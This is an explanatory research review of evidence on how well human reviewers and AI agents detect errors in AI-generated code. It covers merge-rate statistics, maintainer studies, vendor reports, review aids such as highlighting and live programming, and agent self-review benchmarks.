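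Many errors in generated code are also familiar. Ji and colleagues cite a study by Fan and colleagues in which programs from an early OpenAI model, also called Codex, contained many common human mistakes. Experience with human code should therefore help a reviewer find faults such as a wrong boundary. The catalogues of unusual bugs are consistent with this, because a model can make both kinds of mistake.

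### Acceptance and discussion on GitHub

The share of pull requests that projects merge is the easiest figure to compare, but the result depends on how researchers compare it. In the infrastructure study, projects merged 78.9% of human pull requests and 87.4% of those from "silent" agents, whose involvement the pull request didn't disclose. But when the researchers compared pull requests within the same project, the agents' merge rate was 4 percentage points lower than the human rate.

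Agent changes can be merged more often than human changes overall, even if they are merged less often in every project, when agents work mainly in projects that accept nearly everything. Suppose one project merges 95% of human changes and 91% of agent changes, and another merges 70% and 66%. If 90% of the agent changes but only 30% of the human ones go to the first project, the overall rates are about 89% for agents and 78% for people.

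An average over several agents also depends on how much of the work each agent did. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), projects merged 83% of Codex's pull requests but only 43% of Copilot's. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* and found that the submitter's characteristics mattered most for whether projects merged them, for both human-written and agent-written changes.

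Comparing work from the same people can reduce these problems. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which projects merged pull requests created with Claude Code less often than human-written ones from the same people. The lower merge rate doesn't show that reviewers found more errors in the Claude Code pull requests. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research in which only 35.7% of agents' rejected pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent.

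Measures of reviewing effort are just as hard to interpret. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review generated code than human code. The generated code may have been harder to check, but it may also have contained more problems, or reviewers may have found it easy to ask an agent for another version.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent-written pull requests with an equal number of human-written ones, matched by project and period. Pull requests from Copilot, Cursor and Devin received more comments than the human ones, while those from Codex received fewer. The difference was largest for Devin. When a Devin pull request and a human one are picked at random, the chance that Devin's has more comments is about 37 percentage points higher than the chance that it has fewer.

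But not all of these comments evaluate the code. In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, Duma and colleagues found that about 26% of people's comments on the agent-written ones were instructions to an agent, compared with 2% on the human-written ones. Instructions such as "now add a test" raise the number of comments, so a large number doesn't necessarily mean that the code was hard to understand.

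On average, projects merged changes from all five agents sooner than human changes, though the difference was negligible for all but Copilot and Codex. This isn't good evidence that the agents' changes were easier to review, because the time to merge includes the hours or days before anyone opens the pull request, and a quick merge may mean that nobody read the code carefully.

Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had given the agent the task. That developer could reasonably be counted as either an independent reviewer or the author, and the choice reverses the result. Agents' work gets independent review more often than human work if the developer counts as a reviewer, and less often if they count as the author.

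Reviewing habits have also changed quickly. In the same data, the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards about 14%, the rate for human-written ones, by early 2026. Comparisons based on 2025 data may therefore be out of date.

### Errors that surface after merging

Counting errors found later comes closer to measuring what reviewers missed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for fixes that edited at least one of the same files as the original change within 30 days. Two researchers judged a sample by hand, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the rest. A person checked some of the fixes the model had identified and found that 90% were correct.

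In the same period, 3.68% of 2,012 agent-written pull requests needed a fix, compared with 2.34% of the human ones. Within the same projects, agent-written pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The agents date from the first half of 2025, so current ones may do better.

This gap could arise even if errors in agents' code are no harder to find. Say that reviewers miss 20 errors in 1,000 human changes and 32 errors in 1,000 agent changes. There are at least two possible explanations:

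| | Human changes | Agent changes, if they contain more errors | Agent changes, if their errors are harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 32 | 32 |
| Share missed | 40% | 40% | 64% |

Counting later fixes gives only the middle row. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would also need to know how many errors the reviewers caught.

Reviewers may never have seen some of these errors, since most agent-written changes at the time had no recorded human review. Developers may also use agents differently, for example by merging a rough version and correcting it a few days later. About 70% of the fixes to agents' work came from the same agent, and half of all fixes made within 30 days came in the first week.

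Among agent-written changes to the same project, one with ten times as much review activity, including comments, had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. This is probably because difficult changes attract more discussion and still end up with more errors, not because review causes errors. It is another reason not to treat the number of comments as a measure of careful review.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about agents. In their matched sample, agents' pull requests were about as likely as human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most differences weren't statistically significant. They studied only Python projects, used data up to November 2025 and counted commits (saved sets of changes) that introduced bugs rather than later fixes. Any of these choices could explain the disagreement. A non-significant difference doesn't show that the rates are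 equal, especially when bugs are rare.

Researchers could instead count reverts, in which a project undoes a change. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) doesn't use reverts as a main outcome, because a project may undo a change during a redesign or routine maintenance even if nothing was wrong with it.

### Maintainers who didn't know who wrote the patch

The maintainer study described earlier, METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), avoids some of these problems. METR didn't tell the four maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch, so their opinions of AI should have had little effect. The patches addressed 95 real problems in the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Human patches for such problems averaged about 17 changed lines, so long changes weren't the difficulty.

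Maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, but only about a third to a half of the agents' patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR adjusts for the maintainers' inconsistency by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

The maintainers rejected some agent patches for failing to solve the problem or for breaking other code, even though METR had told them the patches passed automated tests. This shows that a reviewer who knows a project can find errors that its tests miss. But METR didn't independently establish which of the passing patches were wrong, so the study can't show how many errors the maintainers accepted, or whether they would have caught more of the errors in human code.

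METR cautions against using the results to compare AI directly with people. The human patches were the versions that the projects had originally merged, and their developers had usually been able to revise them after feedback, while each agent had only one attempt. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches. Other conditions favoured the agents. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests and removed leftover debugging files from the agents' patches.

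Many of the maintainers' objections concerned code quality, and some of the human patches they rejected needed only small changes. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, well above the share they accepted. The gap between the human and agent acceptance rates therefore reflects maintainers' preferences as well as whether the patches work.

The benchmark also affected which patches the maintainers saw. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests from real projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. METR may therefore have left out correct patches that solved a problem in an unusual way. This probably made little difference, since a check of 27 problems found only one where the tests rejected a valid patch. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and METR says more recent ones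 might produce different results.

### What the companies' figures count

The often-repeated claim that AI-written code has 1.7 times as many problems as human code comes from CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025). CodeRabbit sells an AI code review tool, so it benefits if people believe that generated code needs more checking.

CodeRabbit counted issues in 470 open-source pull requests. It found an average of 10.83 issues in the 320 that showed signs of AI help and 6.45 in the 150 that didn't, which it assumed people had written. Some of those 150 may have been partly AI-written, which would probably make the measured gap too small.

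This count includes formatting, naming and readability issues as well as bugs. The figure is also an average per pull request, not per line, so if the AI-assisted pull requests were 1.7 times as long, they would have had about the same number of issues per line as the others. Even if generated code has more issues, they aren't necessarily harder for a person to find.

*Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, a CodeRabbit-sponsored Stack Overflow article, argues that logic errors are the easiest to overlook because the code can seem reasonable until someone works through it. This is plausible, but the article offers no experiment with reviewers to support it. The article also contradicts the announcement on error handling. The announcement says that gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in AI-assisted code, while the article says that such code was almost twice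 as likely to check for errors.

Others also changed the meaning of the 1.7 figure as they repeated it. New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026) says that generated code causes roughly 1.7 times more critical runtime issues, meaning problems in running programs, and links to CodeRabbit's report. But CodeRabbit had examined pull requests, not running programs. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* then credited the finding to New Relic's own study.

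New Relic, which sells software for monitoring programs in use, surveyed 200 American managers and executives who all had some say over buying software. Of these, 94% rated generated code as higher in quality than human code, and 78% said that production incidents (failures in software that customers use) had increased over the past year. New Relic concludes that generated code looks better in review than it performs afterwards.

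The survey only weakly supports that conclusion. The respondents gave general impressions and didn't review any code for the study, and many may not review code in their jobs. Incidents could also have increased because their companies released more software. New Relic's *State of AI Coding 2026*, a separate article, describes the increase as "directly tied to AI code", but the survey result covers production incidents in general.

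### What developers believe

Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to label the themes in 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads from 2025 and 2026 in which developers discuss reviewing generated code. They then worked largely by hand to build a theory of how AI affects code review. The theory contains 67 cause-and-effect relationships that developers describe.

Developers often write that polished code makes reviewers read less carefully and miss more errors. Others say they treat generated code as the work of an overconfident junior colleague and read every line, which takes longer but catches more errors. If both reactions are common, they could partly cancel out in an average over many reviewers, which might help explain why experiments with authorship labels haven't found a clear effect on error detection.

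Developers also repeatedly say that they don't know what a change was meant to do, which leaves them without a standard to judge it by. Reconstructing its purpose takes time and makes reviewing more tiring. Many also complain about volume. Someone who has to review 200 agent-written pull requests may skim all of them, even if none is harder to review than a human-written one. A team could address that problem by giving reviewers more time or accepting fewer changes, but neither would help much if the code itself were misleading.

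The researchers present these relationships as hypotheses and didn't test them. Their sources over-represent outspoken early adopters and include companies promoting products, and a language model may have written some of the posts. Developers' accounts are better evidence of what reviewing feels like than of how many errors people miss. Opinions also differ by role, since nearly all of New Relic's managers rated generated code above human code.

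### What a fair experiment would hold equal

A fair experiment would give people and a current model the same tasks, the same task descriptions and access to the same project. All the changes should be at the same stage, either first drafts or versions revised after feedback. Reviewers should have equal time and tools and know the project equally well, and the researchers shouldn't tell them whether a person or the model wrote the code.

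Length is harder to deal with because, if models write longer solutions to the same task, matching solutions by length would remove one reason their code might be harder to review. Researchers could compare unmatched solutions to measure how difficult generated code is to review in practice, and also compare length-matched solutions to see whether anything besides length makes it difficult.

The experiment would also need to separate the effect of the surrounding code from the effect of the errors themselves. Researchers could plant the same error in a human solution and a generated one to test whether the surrounding code makes it harder to spot. They would also need natural errors from both, since models may make mistakes that are harder to spot in any code. Independent experts and extensive tests would have to establish which programs were wrong before the reviews began.

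The researchers could let half of the reviewers question whoever wrote the change, whether a person or a model, to test whether this makes a difference. The answers might reveal the author's intention or persuade reviewers to accept an error. Human authors' answers could also reveal that a person wrote the code, so the researchers would need to analyze these reviews separately.

The results should include the false acceptance rate, the false alarm rate and the time spent. If reviewers catch the same share of errors in both kinds of code but take twice as long on generated code, the generated code is harder to review.

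Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose reviewers accept 40% of wrong human-written programs and 50% of wrong generated ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual statistical threshold, researchers would need about 390 independent reviews of wrong programs in each group. METR's 47 human patches would have been far too few, even if all had been wrong.

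## Which aids help reviewers find these errors?

Few aids have clearly raised the number of serious errors that people find. The largest measured gain came in a 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, where telling reviewers to look for security flaws raised their success rate from 12% to 54%. The evidence for tools is weaker. Developers who started from an automated review reported more minor issues but no more of the serious ones. Highlights and live displays of a program's values looked promising, but the experiments were too small to confirm that people became more accurate. Written explanations made no measurable difference to accuracy overall. Automated reviewers have improved a lot since most of these experiments, so these results may understate how much current tools could help.

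### Reading an automated review first

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience, review short programs in Java or Python. They had planted 48 issues in 12 programs, avoiding any that would make a program crash.

For some reviews, the developers worked alone. For others, they started from a review by ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, and could keep, reword or delete its comments and add their own. In a third condition, they started from a review that pointed out every planted issue. The researchers had written this one themselves, but told participants that a tool had generated it. They analysed 24 reviews from each condition:

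| | Working alone | ChatGPT's review | Review listing every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Total time (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

ChatGPT's reviews had already named 42% of the planted issues on average, and the developers who received them found few of the rest. These developers reported more issues overall, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted issues an average of 2.2 and ChatGPT's additional issues 1.6. One serious bug that ChatGPT missed was in a function that should have converted numbers to hexadecimal (base 16) but used base 8. The function still gave the right answer for numbers up to 7.

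The automated review also changed where developers looked, and those who received it mostly commented on lines it had already marked. As a group, developers who started from ChatGPT's review commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those who worked without it. When several people review the same change, they are more likely to overlook the same lines if they start from the same comments.

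The time differences weren't statistically significant, but even a complete and correct review didn't save time, presumably because people still had to read each comment and check it against the code.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about subtle errors. About two-thirds of the planted issues in Python and over three-quarters in Java were problems that don't make a program give wrong results, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation. The estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on the odds of finding a planted issue was almost zero, but the uncertainty range included both halving and doubling the odds.

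The study doesn't give a false alarm rate either. Developers kept 89% of the issues in ChatGPT's reviews on average, which could mean that most were valid or that people seldom rejected even invalid ones. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing an automated review only after a person has submitted their own comments. They didn't test this, but *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites an experiment with other AI decision aids in which people overrelied on the AI less often when they had to work on the task before seeing its answer, though this took more effort.

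Such tools can produce a lot of unhelpful feedback on real projects. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a study by Steenhoek and colleagues in which 17 professional developers checked their companies' code with a tool that finds and fixes security flaws. Only 18% of its alerts were useful without significant problems. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 pull requests and made only 10% of the suggestions that human reviewers had made. About 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful, so someone would have had to read and discard the rest.

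### What newer review agents catch

Repeats of Tufano's experiment with current models are hard to find, but researchers have tested newer agents without human reviewers. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 changes to public projects, each containing a bug that a person later identified. They asked agents to review the changes without telling them that a bug existed. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. Five months earlier, the figure for Opus 4.6 was 47.7%.

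At its highest effort setting, Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the project accepted the change, and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards. The second figure suggests that an agent can find many of the errors that get past people. But the score measures only whether a comment matches the known bug, so an agent that also raised four false alarms would score the same as one whose comments were all useful.

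The agents did worse on large changes that mixed several kinds of work, and on bugs that a reviewer could confirm only by reasoning about distant parts of the program. Performance also fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where finding the bugs more often required knowledge of the project. Agents mostly read and searched the code instead of running it, and Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its turns. Misleading comments or descriptions of the change also fooled some agents, as they sometimes fool people.

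*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports a much lower detection rate, with the best systems catching about a third of the defects. It recommends using agents to assist human reviewers rather than to decide which changes a project accepts. The two benchmarks use different bugs and scoring, so they don't give reviewers a single detection rate to rely on.

### Agents that check their own work

An agent can also look for mistakes before a person sees the code. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 212 tasks from 35 public projects. A developer had originally completed each task but introduced a defect, which a later change fixed. Half of these fixes came more than 88 days later.

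The researchers gave each agent the original task without mentioning the defect, then ran the tests from both changes. On average, agents completed the task 60.7% of the time, but completed it and avoided the defect only 14.8% of the time. The best result was 24.5%, from Claude Opus 5. When the researchers described the defect to five of the models and asked for a repair, the models succeeded 91% of the time, so they evidently had more trouble thinking of the problem than fixing it.

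All eleven models failed a task in which changing the order of two steps made a library read the same values twice. This simplified function has a similar fault:

```python
def build(fields):
    check_order(fields)
    return [make(field) for field in fields]
```

The function works if `fields` is a list, but users of the library often supplied a generator, a Python object that produces each value only once. `check_order` then uses up the values, and the function returns an empty list. The real fix was one line that stored the values before anything read them.

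Agents avoided 12.5% of silent defects and 18.5% of loud ones, again counting only cases in which they also completed the task. They were also about 5 percentage points less successful on major defects than minor ones. These two results overlap because the researchers defined major defects as those that silently give wrong results to most users.

Despite the paper's title, these figures don't show how often an agent notices a mistake in its own code. They show how often it avoids a particular mistake that a person once made. Patel and colleagues tested self-review separately, on three models. Each agent inspected its finished work with its built-in review command and repaired any problems it found. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of tasks out of 212:

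| | Task completed, before and after self-review | Task completed and defect avoided, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 165, then 145 | 52, then 76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 179, then 148 | 39, then 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 127, then 121 | 36, then 39 |

According to the paper's introduction, self-review didn't help agents avoid the defects, but all three models improved in these results, although Sonnet improved only slightly. After self-review, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the defect in 12 more tasks but failed 31 more of the requested tasks. A false alarm does more damage in self-review than in a review written for a person, because the agent can act on it and break working code without anyone approving the change.

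Asking GPT-5.6 Sol to consider unstated edge cases from the start worked better. It added 28 successes on the combined measure and lost only 4 completed tasks. The same request made Sonnet 5 worse on both measures, so it isn't a reliable fix.

### Bugs that agents report and bugs that maintainers fix

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents find the bugs that matter to a project's maintainers. The researchers took 20 projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and identified 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then had agents using ten models search the old versions, a few files at a time. The most successful run found 20.8% of these bugs. No more than 8.1% of the agent's reports in any run matched one of them.

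Most of the other reports described real bugs. A panel of models tried to reproduce a sample of them and confirmed 84%. A person who hadn't seen the panel's verdicts graded 180 reports and agreed with the panel on 93% of those that both could decide. Report quality varied by model. For three models, the panel confirmed only 64% to 73% of reports, compared with 89% to 95% for the others.

Even valid reports take time to read. The run that found the most maintainer-fixed bugs produced 8,285 reports, or about 414 per project. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at their current pace, maintainers would leave more than two-thirds of the valid bugs unfixed for at least ten years.

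Agents and maintainers also differed in the types of bug they dealt with:

| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Unhandled extreme or empty value | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| No branch for a kind of input that the program supports | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a table that the program consults | 5.1% | 0.7% |

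Agents therefore seem well suited to finding one-line errors, such as the wrong rounding in the online shop's page count. They report relatively few omissions that someone would notice by comparing the code with everything it is supposed to handle. Bugs that appear only in a particular environment also made up a smaller share of agents' reports (4.7%) than of maintainers' fixes (10.8%).

Maintainers probably learned about many of these bugs from users or by running the software, so a person reading the code might not have found the missing branches. The reference list also contains mistakes, since a manual check of 100 sampled bugs rejected 12.

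### When several agents miss the same errors

Different models tended to find the same bugs. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times and checked which of the maintainer-fixed bugs other models found. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a bug that all nine runs had found, but only a 5% chance of finding one that all nine had missed. If the models had found bugs at random within each type, the chance would have been between 12% and 17%.

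Some bugs are easier to find than others, which would produce such a pattern even if the models worked quite differently. But a person who relies on several agents has the same problem whatever the cause. Suppose 10 of 100 changes are wrong, and an agent flags 70% of the wrong changes and 10% of the right ones. It passes 3 wrong changes and 81 right ones, so about 3.6% of the changes it passes are wrong.

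A second agent with the same rates could reduce this figure from 3.6% to about 1.2% if its mistakes were independent of the first agent's. If it made exactly the same mistakes, the figure would not change, and its approval would give the reviewer no new information. Real agents fall between these two cases. In *PROBE*, one run of the model Muse Spark 1.3 found about 16% of the maintainer-fixed bugs, while five runs together found 26.7%.

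The errors that remain after an automated review are therefore a skewed sample, probably with a larger share of missing cases and of faults that depend on the environment or on distant code. If reviewers then look mainly where the agent has commented, as Tufano's participants did, they will spend the least time where the remaining errors are.

One sensible response would be to let agents check the arithmetic while a person lists what the program should handle and looks for anything missing, but none of these studies tested that division of work. *PROBE* also doesn't test whether a model overlooks the same errors as the model that wrote the code, because it used existing projects rather than code written by the models under test.

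### Highlighting doubtful code

A tool can highlight the parts of a program most likely to be wrong and leave the reviewer to judge them. One way to choose these parts is by the probabilities the model computed as it generated the code. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared this method with highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit.

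The researchers predicted those edits by first giving the same generated programs to other programmers. The tool highlighted a token if at least four of the six people who worked on that program had changed it. The other method highlighted tokens to which the model had given a probability below about 0.69, a cutoff that made the total amount of highlighting about the same for both methods.

Thirty employees of a large technology company then corrected three programs each, one with each kind of highlighting and one with none. They had up to ten minutes per program and could run its tests:

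| Average | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed at the end | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |

The differences in tests passed could easily be due to chance. Participants were significantly faster with highlights on likely edits than with highlights on low-probability tokens, but it was less clear whether they were faster than with no highlights. Many participants ran out of time, which probably made the differences in time look smaller.

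In one task, the program converted numbers to base 7 but added an extra "0" to every result. Highlights of likely edits marked only that "0". The low-probability highlights instead marked correct words such as `if`, `else` and `return`. A model may give a token a low probability just because several other tokens would also work, as with variable names. Low-probability highlights can therefore produce many false alarms, and one participant said there were so many that they ignored the highlights completely.

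When the tool highlighted tokens that were likely to be edited, participants left 35% of them unchanged, compared with 54% of the same tokens without highlighting. Highlighting low-probability tokens hardly affected how often people changed them.

This result shows what good highlights could do, not what an available tool does. The researchers knew where to place the highlights because six people had already repaired each program. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a tool could learn to predict edits from records of how programmers change generated code, but its predictions for new code would probably be worse. Some of the errors were also far from subtle, including invalid Python syntax in one program.

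Highlights also work poorly for omissions, because there is no wrong token to mark. In the base 7 task, removing the highlighted "0" was enough to pass all the tests, but the program still failed in one unusual case. Three of the nine people who saw the likely-edit highlights submitted a program with this fault, as did three of ten with low-probability highlights and two of eleven with none. The first group submitted it sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 for those with low-probability highlights and 7.5 for those with none. They may have stopped checking once they had dealt with the highlight, but the groups are too small to tell.

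### Showing values beside the code

Live programming displays a program's values beside its lines and updates them whenever the code changes, so a reader doesn't have to add print statements and rerun the program. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 17 people, mostly students. Eight used the live display, and the other nine had a button that ran the program and showed its output.

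Everyone had to choose from five generated solutions to each of two problems and correct the code if necessary. One problem was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text and, in case of a tie, to return the pair that comes first alphabetically. None of the five solutions was correct, and several ignored the rule about ties. This simplified function has the same error:

```python
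def most_common_pair(text):
    counts = {}
    for i in range(len(text) - 1):
        pair = text[i:i+2]
        counts[pair] = counts.get(pair, 0) + 1
    return max(counts, key=counts.get)
```

For "nanan", the function returns "na", although "an" is just as common and should come first. Someone who sees only the output may not realise there was a tie. A live display would also show that `counts` is `{"na": 2, "an": 2}`, which makes the tie obvious.

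Five of the eight people with the live display noticed the error by looking at intermediate values. Of the nine without it, three accepted a wrong solution. On the other problem, which involved a table of dog data, three people without the display ran out of time before working out which solutions were correct. Nobody with the display accepted a wrong solution or ran out of time.

This is encouraging, but the difference wasn't statistically significant on either problem. With groups this small, a gap of three failures to none would arise by chance about 21% of the time. People with the display weren't significantly faster either, although they found the data problem less demanding and less frustrating. The study didn't measure how often people rejected a correct solution.

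The display can reveal an error only if the input triggers it. The researchers had supplied a text with a tie for the most common pair. Without the tie, the intermediate values would have looked fine. A live display of the shop's page count also wouldn't reveal the lost item if the reader tried only 100 items. Ferdowsi and colleagues also limited their study to small, self-contained tasks, partly because live programming offers little support for complex programs.

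### Explanations and warnings

Models can easily add an explanation to their code, but an accurate explanation may not reveal an error. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, accurate comments didn't help people judge assertions, although the researchers had predicted they would. People also spent longer on each assertion with an accurate comment than with none (about 115 seconds, compared with 94).

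One reason may be that an error can sound as reasonable in English as it looks in code. An accurate comment on the assertion that fails on the list 4, 4 would say that it checks for two different numbers closer together than the threshold. The reader still has to think of a list with a repeated number to see what is wrong.

Incomplete comments, which made people more confident, reduced the odds of a correct judgment by about 42% compared with accurate comments. The effect of comments didn't differ significantly between correct and incorrect assertions, so this experiment doesn't show that explanations simply make people accept more assertions.

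*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites experiments on other AI systems in which explanations could lead people to rely more on a system whether or not it was right. Something similar may have happened to one participant in the live programming study, who chose a solution partly because of its comments. According to the first comment, the code resolved ties alphabetically, but it didn't.

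Explanations may help more when they show what the program did as it ran instead of just restating the code's purpose, because readers can compare that behavior with the result they expected. Virk and Liu cite studies in which people who weren't expert programmers could understand and fix generated code with the help of plain-language descriptions, especially if these clarified jargon and showed the program's behavior.

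Warnings about the tool have also worked poorly. *Helpful or Harmful?* describes an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which 76 people used a version of ChatGPT altered to recommend MD5, an outdated method of protecting passwords. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompt overcame people's tendency to rely too much on the chatbot. The instruction Braz and colleagues gave their reviewers worked much better, perhaps partly because those reviewers were checking a finished change rather than taking advice from a chatbot.
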